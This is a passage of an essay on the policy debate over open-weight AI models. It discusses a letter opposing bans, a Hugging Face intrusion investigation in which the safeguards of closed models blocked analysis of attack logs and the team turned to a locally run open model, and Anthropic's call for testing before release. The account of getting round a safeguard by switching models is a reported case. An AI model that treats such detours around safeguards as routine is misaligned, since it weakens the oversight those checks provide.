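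An incident that same month supports them. Commey describes how Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its systems. Safeguards on the closed commercial models it tried first blocked analysis of the records because these contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model running on its own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company.

The incident is good evidence for having some capable open models, but it only weakly supports releasing another. GLM 5.2 was already available, and Commey notes that emergency responders could keep a vetted private copy of an unpublished model. The benefit also falls outside research on jailbreaks. The letter is mainly an argument against prohibiting open weights, and one can accept it while objecting to a particular release.

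Commercial interests don't fully explain who signed. Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, was among the first. Google and OpenAI signed within days even though most of their models are closed, but Anthropic had not signed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in a statement covered by SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). He wants safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed.

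Anthropic and the signatories therefore agree about most small models. They disagree about what should count as evidence of *M* for the most capable ones. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests before release. Tests can overstate the harm, because many people who could misuse a model never will. But by the time real attacks have demonstrated the harm of an open model, its developer can no longer withdraw it.
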